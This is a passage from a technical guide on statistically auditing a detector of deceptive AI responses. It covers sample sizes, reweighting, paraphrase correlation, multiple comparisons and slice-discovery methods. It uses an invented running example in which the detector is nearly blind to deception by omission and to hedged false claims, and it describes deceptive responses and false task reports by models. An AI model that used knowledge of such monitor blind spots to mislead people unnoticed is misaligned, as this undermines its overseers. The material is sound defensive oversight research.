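Even good detectors can fail a test that allows no misses. The last column of this table gives the chance that a detector with 97% true recall passes the test for a single subcategory.

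| Misses allowed | Cases for one subcategory | Cases for each of 50 | Chance of passing at 97% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 66 | 41% |
| 1 | 46 | 89 | 60% |
| 2 | 61 | 108 | 72% |

With 66 cases and no misses allowed, the same detector would pass only 13% of the time. An auditor who can test about 100 cases per subcategory should therefore decide in advance how many misses to allow, instead of requiring a perfect score.

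Finding a near-total blind spot takes far fewer cases. If recall is 5%, a sample of ten cases will almost certainly include at least five misses. At a recall of 90%, the chance of that many misses is only 0.16%. A first pass with ten cases in each of 50 subcategories takes 500 cases and would reveal every failure as bad as the one on omissions. It would not rule out milder weaknesses in any subcategory.

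### Oversampling and reweighting

Random sampling is a poor way to get these cases. If omissions are 2% of deceptive responses, the auditor needs 1,450 deceptive responses to get 29 omissions on average, and about 1,900 to be 95% sure of getting that many. Someone would also have to find those deceptive responses among far more honest ones. The practical alternative is to oversample by building or collecting a fixed number of cases in each subcategory, however rare it is.

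Oversampling distorts the total. If the auditor tests 100 common deceptions and 100 omissions and the detector catches 97 and 5, it has caught 51% of the test set. To estimate recall in deployment, the auditor weights each subcategory by *w*ₖ, its share of the target cases that the detector meets in use:

*R* = Σ *w*ₖ × *R*ₖ

With weights of 0.98 and 0.02, this gives 95.2% again. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows the effect of the wrong weights on a benchmark of 500 coding tasks from 12 software projects. Samples that gave every eligible project the same chance of selection, however many tasks it had, produced average scores 3 to 4 points below the score on all 500 tasks. Reweighting the tasks by difficulty removed most of that error.

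In a safety audit, the share of deceptions in each subcategory may be unknown. Unnoticed deceptions don't appear in statistics, and the shares change once a model or an attacker learns what works, so it is better to report overall recall for several plausible mixes. For example, if omissions were 10% of deceptions instead of 2%, the same detector would catch 88% overall.

### Paraphrases are not independent cases

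The calculations so far assume that the cases are independent. An auditor who writes ten omissions and has a language model paraphrase each one ten times has 100 texts, but they give much less information than 100 independent cases would. If the detector misses one version, it will probably miss most of the others.

The design effect measures the loss. For *m* versions of each base case,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

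Here *ρ* is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between base cases. It is 0 if results for versions of the same case are no more alike than results for unrelated cases, and 1 if all versions of a case always get the same result. The effective sample size is the number of texts divided by the design effect.

Qiu tested the formula on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants. For one small model, *ρ* was 0.74. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the design effect is 7.66, so 100 problems are worth about 13 independent ones. When Qiu drew such samples repeatedly, the standard deviation of the score was 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. (The formula predicts a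 ratio of 2.8 between the two standard deviations, but the actual ratio was 3.5. The samples of 100 templates used up much of the available pool, which made them steadier than the formula assumes.)

Detectors show the same effect. Waibl and colleagues disguised each harmful request in nine ways, and the resulting attack set had a median design effect of 1.8. Another of their sets contains 8,233 attacks built from only ten requests. Its design effect was about 53, so it holds about as much information as 155 independent attacks. These figures imply a *ρ* of only 0.06 to 0.10, but even a weak correlation matters when each base case has hundreds of versions. Paraphrases differ from each other less than disguises do, so their *ρ* is probably higher.

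Writing more base cases is the best protection. With a *ρ* of 0.74, going from five to ten versions of each reduces the standard deviation by only 2%. If the auditor has to use several versions, the interval's width should be multiplied by the square root of the design effect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for estimating this adjustment from the results. On a reading test with many questions per passage, it tripled the standard error. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements such methods, but they need a reasonable number of base cases. In Qiu's tests of a similar method, which resamples whole groups of problems, the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with two software projects. Taking *ρ* from earlier results on other problems or systems worked better. An auditor has to do this anyway when a detector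 catches every case in a subcategory, because the results then contain no variation from which to estimate *ρ*.

Running the same case several times doesn't add cases either.

### False discoveries among many subcategories

Suppose a detector has a true recall of 90% in all 50 subcategories, so it has no blind spots, and the auditor tests 30 cases in each. In any one subcategory, the chance of seven or more misses is 2.6%. The chance that at least one of the 50 has that many is 1 − 0.974⁵⁰, or about 73%. That subcategory would have an observed recall of 77% or less and a Wilson interval entirely below 90%, so the auditor would probably report a weakness that doesn't exist.

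A Bonferroni correction prevents most of these errors by requiring ten misses out of 30 instead of seven, but it also overlooks more real weaknesses. Another approach is to flag subcategories with at least seven misses and then test each of them on 30 fresh cases. Requiring eight misses in the fresh sample is strict enough if no more than six subcategories are retested.

| Rule | Misses needed out of 30 | Chance of any false discovery if recall is 90% in all 50 | Chance of finding a subcategory with 70% recall |
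|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7 | 73% | 84% |
| Bonferroni | 10 | 2% | 41% |
| Fresh sample | 7, then 8 | 1% | 60% |

All three rules would almost certainly find a subcategory with 5% recall, so the choice between them matters only for moderate weaknesses. Drawing a fresh sample works best for these because it adds cases only in subcategories where the first result was low. It also gives a less biased estimate of recall, since the auditor picked the subcategory for its low first result, which was probably due in part to bad luck.

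False-discovery-rate control is a compromise between no correction and Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false discoveries among everything flagged, rather than the chance of making even one. The usual method sorts the 50 subcategories by *p*-value (here the chance of at least as many misses as observed if recall were 90%), from smallest to largest. It compares the first with 0.001, the second with 0.002 and so on, then flags everything up to the last one that is below its limit. Suppose a detector is almost blind in five subcategories and misses nine of 30 cases in a sixth. The *p*-value for nine misses is 0.002, which is above Bonferroni's limit of 0.001 but below the sixth limit of 0.006, so this method flags the sixth subcategory too.

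Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, compare corrections for multiple comparisons using a trial of an infant-health programme at eight sites. Without correction, the programme had a statistically significant effect at seven sites. The effect remained significant at six sites with false-discovery-rate control and at five with the Bonferroni correction. For subcategories that overlap, such as omissions and reports by coding agents, *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) offers a resampling method that calculates bounds valid for all groups at once.

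In a safety audit, wrongly flagging a subcategory as a blind spot leads to some extra testing, while missing a real blind spot may allow harm. This favours a lenient first pass, followed by testing the flagged subcategories on fresh cases.

### Partial pooling can smooth away a blind spot

Gelman and colleagues themselves prefer a different approach. Nobody believes that a detector has exactly the same recall everywhere, they would argue, so testing that assumption 50 times makes little sense. They recommend a multilevel model, which treats the true recalls as draws from a common distribution and pulls each estimate towards the average. This is partial pooling. In its simplest form,

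pooled estimate = *B* × observed recall + (1 − *B*) × average recall

where *B* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²), *τ* is the standard deviation of the true recalls across subcategories, and *s* is the standard error in this one. The noisier the subcategory, the smaller *B* is and the harder the model pulls.

Pooling works well when real differences are small. Gelman and colleagues simulated a study of coaching in eight schools whose true effects differed only slightly. Ordinary comparisons found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences were in the right direction. With the multilevel model, a significant difference appeared in 5% of the simulations. Pooling also helps with tiny samples. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates for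 groups with fewer than 25 observations.

This method can hide a blind spot because it pulls extreme results toward the average. Suppose average recall is 94%, *τ* is 5 points, and the detector catches 3 of 10 cases in one subcategory. The standard error there is 14.5 points, so *B* is about 0.11 and the pooled estimate is 87%, which would not raise concern even though observed recall was 30%. The model assumes a bell curve in which a true recall of 30% would be almost 13 standard deviations below the average, so it treats most of the shortfall as noise. Even if the detector caught 30 of 100 cases, the pooled estimate would be 59%.

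In practice the model estimates *τ* from the data, and a severe blind spot would raise that estimate and somewhat reduce the smoothing. Using a distribution with heavier tails also reduces the smoothing of extreme values. But an auditor looking for rare, severe failures should still report the raw counts next to any pooled estimates, and should never clear a subcategory on the pooled estimate alone.

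### What each summary figure rewards

Readers of an audit will want one number, and whichever number the auditor picks will become a target for the developer.

| Summary figure | Improvement it rewards | How to improve it without improving the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-subcategory recall | Repairing the weakest subcategory | Test fewer subcategories, or merge a weak one with a strong one |
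| Number of subcategories above a floor | Lifting those just below the floor | Split an easy subcategory into several |
| Gap between the worst subcategory and overall recall | Making recall more even | Let recall fall on the common kinds |

Worst-subcategory recall is the most relevant measure when an attacker or a model can choose how to behave. The count of subcategories above a recall floor better shows how broadly the detector works, but with a floor of 80%, a subcategory with 5% recall counts the same as one with 79%. The gap shows how misleading the overall score is, though a detector that is equally bad everywhere has no gap.

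Sampling noise makes the lowest observed recall look worse than the detector's true recall. If 50 subcategories each have a true recall of 90% and 30 test cases, the lowest observed recall will be about 76% on average. Testing only five of them would give a lowest recall of about 83%, so the more thorough audit makes the same detector look worse. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that noise exaggerates every common measure of differences between groups, including the gap between the best and worst groups and the largest gap between any group and the average. The exaggeration is greatest when some groups are small.

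Lum and colleagues propose subtracting the average variance due to sampling from the variance of the results across groups. If little remains, chance can explain the differences. In a model that predicts people's incomes, uncorrected figures showed clear differences in recall between racial groups and between age groups. After this correction and another for the resampling used to calculate the confidence intervals, they could no longer rule out that recall was equal across groups in either comparison.

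A simpler remedy for a published figure is to use the lower end of each interval, for instance by counting a subcategory as above the floor only if its whole interval is above it. Small samples then count against the developer, who can narrow the intervals by testing more cases. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) found that fairness measures built on hypothesis tests, which account for sample size in a similar way, encourage people to collect more data.

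### A worked audit

The table applies all this to the deception detector from the running example, at its threshold of 2% false positives on ordinary honest responses. The figures are again invented. The auditor has split the common kinds of deception into five subcategories and set a recall floor of 80%. Each subcategory has 100 deceptive cases and 100 honest look-alikes. Evasion and omission did not clear the floor in the first sample, so the auditor built 200 fresh cases for each and measured their recall on those cases alone.

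| Subcategory | Share of deceptions | Caught, first sample | Caught, fresh sample | Recall (95% interval) | Look-alikes flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain falsehood | 60% | 99/100 | – | 99% (95–100%) | 2% | Above floor |
| Exaggeration | 16% | 96/100 | – | 96% (90–98%) | 5% | Above floor |
| Evasion | 10% | 80/100 | 180/200 | 90% (85–93%) | 6% | Above floor |
| Fabricated evidence | 7% | 98/100 | – | 98% (93–99%) | 74% | Too many false alarms |
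| False task report | 5% | 90/100 | – | 90% (69–97%) | 4% | Undecided |
| Omission | 2% | 6/100 | 10/200 | 5% (3–9%) | 3% | Blind spot |

At this threshold, the detector flags omissions only slightly more often than similar honest responses, so it can barely tell them apart. Recall on evasion looked low at first, but it was clearly above the floor in the fresh sample. The detector catches nearly all fabricated evidence, but it also flags 74% of honest responses that cite real evidence, so it is probably reacting mainly to the presence of citations.

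The detector has the same recall on false task reports as on evasion, but the interval is much wider because the auditor made the 100 reports by paraphrasing ten base cases ten times each. With an assumed *ρ* of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the effective sample is 18 cases. If the auditor had treated the reports as independent, the interval would have been 83% to 94% and the detector would have passed on this subcategory. Settling whether it passes would take more base cases, not more paraphrases. Widening all the intervals to allow for six comparisons changes none of the results in the table.

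The detector caught 469 of the 600 cases in the first sample, or 78%, but this is a poor estimate of overall recall because the sample overrepresents omissions, at one case in six. Weighting each subcategory's recall by its share in the second column gives an overall recall of 95.2%, the same figure that originally hid the problem. Worst-subcategory recall is 5%, 90 points below overall recall.

If the developer reports evasion and omission together as "indirect deception", their combined recall, weighted by share, is (0.10 × 90% + 0.02 × 5%) / 0.12, or about 76%. The gap to overall recall shrinks to 19 points, just below the 20-point threshold for a blind spot, even though the detector still misses 19 out of 20 omissions.

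## Finding subcategories that nobody listed: slice discovery

The auditor in the worked example found the blind spot on omissions because omission was on the list, but slice discovery doesn't need a list. An algorithm takes a set of test cases, their true labels and the detector's scores, and returns groups of cases, called slices, in which errors are common. A person or a language model then tries to identify what the cases in each slice have in common. Bissoto and colleagues ran an algorithm of this kind on chest X-rays and skin photographs.

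The difficulty in slice discovery is finding groups that are both full of errors and possible for people to describe. Either property is easy to get alone, since all of a detector's misses together form a slice with 0% recall, and any sorting by topic produces groups that people can describe. The best-known methods date from 2018 to 2023. Researchers built most of them for photographs, medical data and tables of records, so an auditor of text detectors has to adapt them.

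To look for blind spots, the auditor should run the slice discovery algorithm on target cases alone, so that every error is a miss. If the set also includes non-target cases, many of the slices may be groups of false alarms.

### Domino

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a method with three steps: embed the cases, cluster them and describe the clusters.

An embedding model turns each case into a list of numbers, so that cases with similar content get similar numbers. For photographs, Domino uses CLIP, which embeds images and text in the same space, so a photo of a dog gets numbers close to those for the words "a photo of a dog".

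Domino then fits a mixture model, which assumes that each case belongs to one of a fixed number of slices. Each slice has a typical embedding with some spread around it, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of verdicts. Fitting the model means choosing these values to maximise the log-likelihood of the data:

Σᵢ log Σⱼ *P*(*S*ⱼ) × *P*(*z*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) × *P*(*y*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ)ᵞ × *P*(*ŷ*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ)ᵞ

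Here *z*ᵢ is the embedding of case *i*, *y*ᵢ its true label, *ŷ*ᵢ the detector's verdict and *S*ⱼ slice *j*. The weight γ sets how much similarity of error counts relative to similarity of content. At γ = 0, the formula describes ordinary clustering by content. Suppose a missed case could belong either to a slice in which 90% of cases are misses or to one in which 10% are. At γ = 1, the verdict favours the first slice by a factor of 9. At γ = 10, the value that Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the factor is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The embedding can offset this factor, because it has over a hundred dimensions and can favour one slice over another by factors just as large. But a high γ produces slices made up almost entirely of misses, whether or not the misses have much in common. The researchers advise lowering γ when slices look incoherent and raising it when they contain few errors.

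They fitted 25 slices and kept those in which the verdicts differed most from the labels. If the auditor includes only target cases, all the labels are the same, so only the embedding and the verdict affect the grouping.

Domino describes a slice by averaging the embeddings of its members and subtracting the average embedding of their class, which removes whatever the slice shares with the rest of the class. It then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest phrase. For a slice of dogs on beaches, that phrase should be "beach" rather than "dog".

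### Regions of high loss

Instead of dividing up all the data, an algorithm can search for one region in which the model does badly. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, search a neural network's final hidden layer, where the network tends to place inputs it treats alike close together. A spotlight has a centre μ and a precision τ, and gives case *i*, with representation *x*ᵢ, the weight

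*k*ᵢ = max(1 − τ‖*x*ᵢ − μ‖², 0)

The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge. The algorithm moves and resizes the spotlight to maximise the weighted average loss inside it, where loss is high when the model is confidently wrong. The weights must add up to at least a chosen minimum so that the spotlight doesn't shrink to the single worst case. To find another region, the algorithm reduces the losses of the cases it has already covered and searches again.

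The researchers tried this on 20,000 Amazon reviews and a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. One spotlight picked out reviews in Spanish, even though the algorithm had no information about language. The model consistently classified these reviews as negative because it had been trained only on English. Listing the reviews with the highest loss would have been much less useful, because almost all of them had wrong labels.

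The minimum spotlight size can be larger than a narrow blind spot. For data other than images, d'Eon and colleagues settled on 5% of the dataset. In the running example, 5% of the 1,000 deceptive responses is 50, but only 20 mislead by omission, so even a perfectly placed spotlight would consist mostly of other deceptions. The auditor could choose a smaller size, but the researchers found that spotlights of about 0.1% were usually too selective to show a meaningful pattern.

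### Errors with the same cause in training

*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) groups errors that have similar causes in the training data. The influence of a training example on a test case is how much the test case's loss would change if the developer removed that example and retrained the model. The paper's method, InfEmbed, estimates this from gradients, without retraining. It gives each case a short vector, chosen so that the dot product of two vectors approximates the influence of one case on the other. A standard clustering algorithm, *k*-means, then groups test cases with similar vectors.

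For a linear probe, the calculation is simple. Leaving out a correction for the curvature of the loss, the similarity between two cases is proportional to

(*y* − *p*)(*y*′ − *p*′) × (*x* · *x*′)

where *y* is 1 for a deceptive response and 0 for an honest one, *p* is the probability of deception that the probe assigned and *x* holds the activations. If the probe confidently missed a deceptive response, *y* − *p* is close to 1. If it confidently caught the response, *y* − *p* is close to 0. The caught cases therefore bunch together near zero, while the missed ones spread out according to their activations. No weight like Domino's γ is necessary, but the auditor does need the probe's training data to trace a slice back to the examples that caused it.

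The researchers also tested a news classifier that had made 475 errors on 7,600 articles. They found nine slices, with 452 articles in total and an accuracy of 3%. One contained 45 business articles, all of which the classifier had called world news, perhaps because they mentioned foreign countries. Another contained 139 articles, most of them labelled "science/technology", which the classifier had usually called business. Many were about the profits and products of technology companies, so the labels may have been wrong.

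An accuracy of 3% over 452 articles means about 438 errors, or 92% of all the errors the classifier made. The method had separated the errors from the correct answers almost completely. The classifier may have correctly handled hundreds of other business articles that mention a country, which the algorithm would have put in a different group. The result therefore doesn't show that the classifier fails on all such articles.

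### Rules over recorded properties

When each case has recorded properties, an algorithm can search for combinations of them. Each combination it finds, such as "language = Spanish and setting = coding agent", already describes the subcategory.

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduced Slice Finder, which compares the losses in each slice with those in the rest of the data. It reports a slice if the difference is significant under Welch's *t*-test, which allows for groups of unequal size and spread, and is also large relative to the spread of the losses. It corrects for the number of slices tested. To keep the rules simple, it leaves out a slice if a broader one, defined by only some of its conditions, already qualifies.

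Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that this may hide the slices with the largest errors. A detector that is somewhat weak on all reports by coding agents could produce the slice "coding agent", and the search would never report that recall is near zero for omissions by coding agents. SliceLine instead gives every combination a score:

score = α × (error rate in slice / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (*n* / size of slice − 1)

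Here *n* is the number of cases, and α sets how much the error rate counts relative to size. SliceLine finds the highest-scoring combinations exactly, without checking all of them. Adding a condition to a rule can never increase the number of cases or errors it covers, so the algorithm can discard a rule and all its narrower versions once none of them can score high enough.

In the running example, omissions made up 20 of the 1,000 cases, and the detector missed 95% of them, compared with 4.8% of all deceptive responses. At α = 0.95, the omissions score about 15, far above the whole dataset, which always scores 0. At α = 0.5, the value listed in the published algorithm, no slice can score above 0, because a slice would need to contain more errors than the whole dataset to do so. SliceLine also excludes slices with fewer than 32 cases or 1% of the data, whichever is larger, so it would skip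 the 20 omissions at any α unless the auditor lowered this limit.

Rule search can use only the properties that someone has recorded. For text, these might include length, language, number of turns and source, and a language model can add others, such as topic or tone. Rules can also apply to the text itself. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) used short pieces of code as filters to catch invalid output from language models. For one small model writing compiler code, the best three of 20 filters caught 51.7% of the errors. One of them, which looked for three operators that don't exist, caught 35.0%. Those errors have a recognisable spelling, unlike omissions.

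### Methods since 2023

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) starts with a different kind of classifier, a concept bottleneck model. This model predicts concepts that people understand, such as "blond hair" or "water in the background", and derives its answer from those predictions alone. CB-SLICE identifies the concepts that most affect the wrong answers and clusters the misclassified cases by their scores on those concepts. It names each slice after the concepts that most determine which cases belong to it.

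The table compares the method with Domino on four image datasets with known weak groups. It shows the share of each slice that belonged to the matching known group, for the slice's ten most typical members and for the whole slice. The classifier was the same for both methods.

| Dataset | Domino, top ten | Domino, whole slice | CB-SLICE, top ten | CB-SLICE, whole slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on the wrong background | 62% | 24% | 83% | 76% |
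| Faces | 64% | 53% | 84% | 66% |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 86% | 40% | 91% | 86% |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 41% | 2% | 100% | 95% |

Domino's slices were much less pure than their top ten members suggested, so an auditor should also read some less typical members before describing a slice. CB-SLICE had an advantage because its list of concepts included the ones that defined the weak groups, such as the background behind a bird. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that it could do worse with an incomplete list. In a text version, a guard model might answer a checklist of questions, such as whether a report mentions every failed test, and base its verdict on the answers. This version could find a blind spot on omissions only if the checklist covered them.

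Other recent methods use a language model to suggest why a system fails. *CASPER* (2026) describes LADDER, which retrieves sentences associated with the errors and prompts a language model to list properties that may be misleading the classifier. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to propose ways that systems for locating objects in images might fail, then tests the proposals on image regions. These methods can suggest a property that forms no cluster in the embedding, but they are limited to what the language model proposes.

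*FailureScope* (2026) groups tasks mostly by which language models fail on them rather than by content. It found that this pattern of failures carried more information about types of failure than the text of the tasks did. The 25 groups were still not sharply separated, with a silhouette score of 0.119 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation. A company with several detectors could similarly group its deceptive responses by which detectors miss them, since responses missed by the same detectors may share a property even if their topics differ.

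### Adapting the methods to text detectors and probes

The choice of embedding largely determines what an auditor can find. An embedding of a response alone can hardly reveal an omission, because the missing fact isn't in the response. The auditor should instead embed the response together with the facts the model had, or embed a sentence written by a language model about how the response might mislead. General text embeddings also tend to group cases by topic, so the first slices may all be topics even when the detector's weakness is unrelated to topic.

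The detector's own representation may not separate subcategories that the detector doesn't distinguish. A linear probe reduces the activations to a single score, and two missed responses with the same score can differ in every other respect. The language model's full activations contain much more information, so the auditor should cluster those instead, preferably using several layers. In a fine-tuned guard model, the final layer has learned to separate harmful from harmless text and may have discarded other distinctions. If the guard never learned to represent omission, its final layer may scatter omissions among honest responses, and Spotlight could not group them. d'Eon and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier that has learned to recognise only backgrounds, so spotlights on its final layer could not group the images by type of bird.

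Eyuboglu and colleagues measured the effect on photographs. When Domino used the classifier's own activations instead of embeddings from an outside model, the share of each slice's ten most typical members that actually belonged there was nearly 15 percentage points lower on average. The gap was much smaller when the classifier had learned a shortcut, probably because its activations then recorded the shortcut. This suggests trying both kinds of embedding, since the auditor does not know the cause in advance.

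Some properties are hard to find with any embedding. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) used activations from the language model Llama 3.1 8B to look for human-defined groups of online comments. Their algorithm repeatedly selected a comment whose group was uncertain and obtained the correct label. A few hundred labels were enough to recognise comments about women or Christians with high accuracy. Groups based on reactions such as "disagree" or "sad" were harder, and some barely improved with up to 1,000 labels. Zhang, Wald and colleagues suggest that groups with similar wording are easier to find. Omissions have no typical wording, so they probably resemble the harder groups. Still, the procedure is useful when an auditor has a handful of similar misses and wants to find more.

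A language model can name the slices. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) showed a language model typical members of each of 64 text clusters, along with texts from neighbouring clusters, and asked for a title, a description and rules about what belongs. When the model then sorted new texts using the descriptions alone, it chose the right cluster 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. This is good evidence that the descriptions were informative, but a sorter with this accuracy would put many cases in the wrong slice. When the aim is to explain a detector's misses, the contrasting texts should include similar cases that it caught, because otherwise the description may name the slice's topic instead of the reason for the misses.

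### How often the methods find a known slice

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a trained classifier and a known weak slice, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created the weaknesses by making a subclass rare in the training data, by introducing a misleading correlation or by corrupting some labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. On photographs, Domino ranked thousands of phrases as possible descriptions of the slice, and the top phrase was the slice's exact name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness.

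Domino therefore missed almost two thirds of the known slices, even in a test designed for this purpose. Rare subclasses, the slices most similar to a narrow blind spot, were generally the hardest to find. The 36% figure may understate Domino's usefulness, since the classifiers probably had other weaknesses, and finding those doesn't raise the score. Where the weakness came from a misleading correlation, Domino did worse on photographs than sorting the cases by true label and verdict.

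InfEmbed did better on the same benchmark. For rare subclasses of photographs, 65% of the ten most typical members of its slices belonged to the right subclass, compared with 40% for Domino. Rankings like these depend partly on who ran the comparison. Spotlight did poorly in tests by Eyuboglu and colleagues and by Konforti and colleagues, but d'Eon and colleagues say the results in the Domino paper don't match their own experience and suspect the settings were wrong.

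### Whether people draw the right conclusion from a slice

Finding a slice helps only if someone then works out what is wrong with the detector. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether people can do this, using 15 computer science students with machine learning experience. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 photographs containing objects that a model was supposed to detect, such as a train or broccoli. For each set, they wrote down the kind of photograph on which they thought the model did badly. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's misses.

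To check a description, the researchers collected up to 40 photographs that fitted it and compared the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on typical photographs of the same object. They counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower on the first set. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
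|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random misses | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random misses was statistically significant. Domino helped, but more than a quarter of the conclusions people drew from its slices were wrong. The researchers took the matching photographs from the pool the algorithms had searched. An auditor should use new cases, because a slice's own misses could otherwise count as evidence for its description.

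Students' descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices were no more likely to be correct when they fitted most of the photographs. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all slices from these two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms look for errors. A slice may contain the photographs of trains in snow in which the model missed the train, and leave out those in which it found the train. Every photograph in the slice then fits the description "trains in snow", even if the model handles snow well.

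Three students saw each slice, but all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Conversations would probably be harder to interpret than photographs, since nobody can take in 20 conversations at a glance. d'Eon and colleagues struggled to find patterns by reading the reviews in their spotlights, and relied on lists of unusually frequent words instead.

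### What slice discovery cannot find

All these methods can find a weakness only if the test set contains correctly labeled cases of it. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's responses is deceptive, and 2% of those mislead by omission. Reviewers would have to check 50,000 responses on average to find one such omission, and several hundred thousand to find enough for a slice. They can't save work by checking only the responses the detector flagged, because the ones it missed aren't among them. If reviewers overlook an omission, they label the response honest, and the algorithm can't find it.

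The methods also return slices when the detector has no real blind spots. As with listed subcategories, a few groups out of many will have low recall by chance, and an algorithm that uses the misses to form groups will make the worst ones look even worse.

One check is to repeatedly shuffle the detector's verdicts among the target cases and rerun the whole procedure each time. If the shuffled verdicts often produce slices as bad as the real ones, the real slices are not evidence of a structured weakness. *FailureScope* used a related test with 1,000 shuffles, and its groups were well outside the range that chance produced. But this check can't show whether a slice's description is correct.

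### Confirming a slice on fresh cases

The remedy is to treat each slice as a possible blind spot that still needs testing. The auditor describes the slice in words, collects new cases that fit the description and measures the detector's recall on them. People who have read only the description should write or select the new cases, because anyone who has seen the slice might copy features that the description doesn't mention.

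Suppose that nobody had listed omission in the running example. The auditor embeds each of the 1,000 deceptive responses together with the facts the model had, fits a mixture model with a low γ and examines the three slices with the lowest recall. A language model describes them and then sorts all 1,000 responses by these descriptions. Finally, the auditor obtains 100 fresh deceptive responses for each description. These are the results, again with invented figures:

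| Description | Flagged in slice | Flagged among all matching responses | Flagged among fresh cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a fact the user needed | 5/22 (23%) | 7/26 (27%) | 7/100 (7%) |
| Concerns company finances | 11/20 (55%) | 140/150 (93%) | 96/100 (96%) |
| Hedges a false claim | 8/16 (50%) | 31/42 (74%) | 78/100 (78%) |

The detector has no particular difficulty with company finances. It caught 140 of the 150 responses on that subject, but the algorithm's slice contained nine of the ten it missed and only 11 of those it caught. Sorting the existing responses by description was enough to reveal this. Sorting them could not have confirmed a weakness, though, because the description came from the same misses.

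Hedged claims are a real but milder weakness. The 95% interval for recall on the fresh cases runs from 69% to 85%, well below the detector's overall recall of 95.2%, but the 17-point gap is less than the 20 points required for a blind spot. To check whether hedging causes the misses, the auditor can remove phrases such as "as far as I know" from the same responses and run the detector on them again.

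The blind spot on omissions is worse than it appeared in the original data, because the 26 matching responses included six ordinary falsehoods that the language model had misclassified and the detector had caught. Recall on the fresh cases is 7% (interval 3% to 14%). Testing three descriptions requires a small correction for multiple comparisons, but the result is too extreme for the correction to matter.

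Normal recall on fresh cases can also mean that the slice is real but its description is wrong. To check, the auditor can run the algorithm on half of the original data and then assign the other half to the slices it found. This assignment must use only the embeddings, because using the detector's verdicts as well would group the misses into the same slices again. If recall in the slice is clearly low in the second half too, the auditor should look for a better description and test it on fresh cases.

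## Searching for failing subgroups with an auditor model and new cases

Slice discovery can only group misses that are already in the test set. To find others, an auditor can train a second model to predict which cases the detector will miss, or have a language model write new cases and concentrate on the kinds the detector misses. Both methods find individual misses quickly, but an auditor can easily mistake a single miss for a blind spot.

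*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a failure case, which is one input that gets a wrong result, from a failure mode, which is a recurring pattern of failures with a common cause. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, tested a commercial classifier that correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but called "I really like this place" neutral. That pair doesn't show whether the classifier fails on praise in the present tense or only on that sentence. To find out, the auditor has to describe the suspected subgroup and measure recall on fresh cases from it, as with a slice.

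### Subgroup size times recall gap

The theory of searching for failing subgroups comes from research on fairness. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, it accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so it looks fair on either attribute alone. A detector could similarly catch false statements in chats and omissions in agents' reports, but miss omissions in chats and false statements in reports. If these four combinations were also equally common, recall would be 50% for each mechanism and each setting, but 0% in two of the combinations.

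Before searching, the auditor has to fix a class of subgroups. Without a limit, the set of all missed cases would count as a subgroup with zero recall, and every imperfect detector would fail the audit. The class might contain every combination of recorded properties, or every group that a linear formula over those properties can pick out. Kearns and colleagues measure how badly a classifier treats each subgroup by multiplying the subgroup's size by the gap. Applied to recall, this gives

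violation = share of target cases in the subgroup × |overall recall − recall in the subgroup|

(They calculate the share among all cases instead of target cases, which multiplies every violation by the same factor.) A detector passes at tolerance γ if no subgroup in the class has a violation above γ.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 deceptive responses in the running example are long, including all 20 omissions, and the detector misses 34 of those 200. Its overall recall is still 95.2%.

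| Subgroup | Share of deceptions | Missed | Recall | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long responses | 20% | 34 of 200 | 83% | 0.0244 |
| Omissions | 2% | 19 of 20 | 5% | 0.0180 |
| Omissions by coding agents | 0.3% | 3 of 3 | 0% | 0.0029 |

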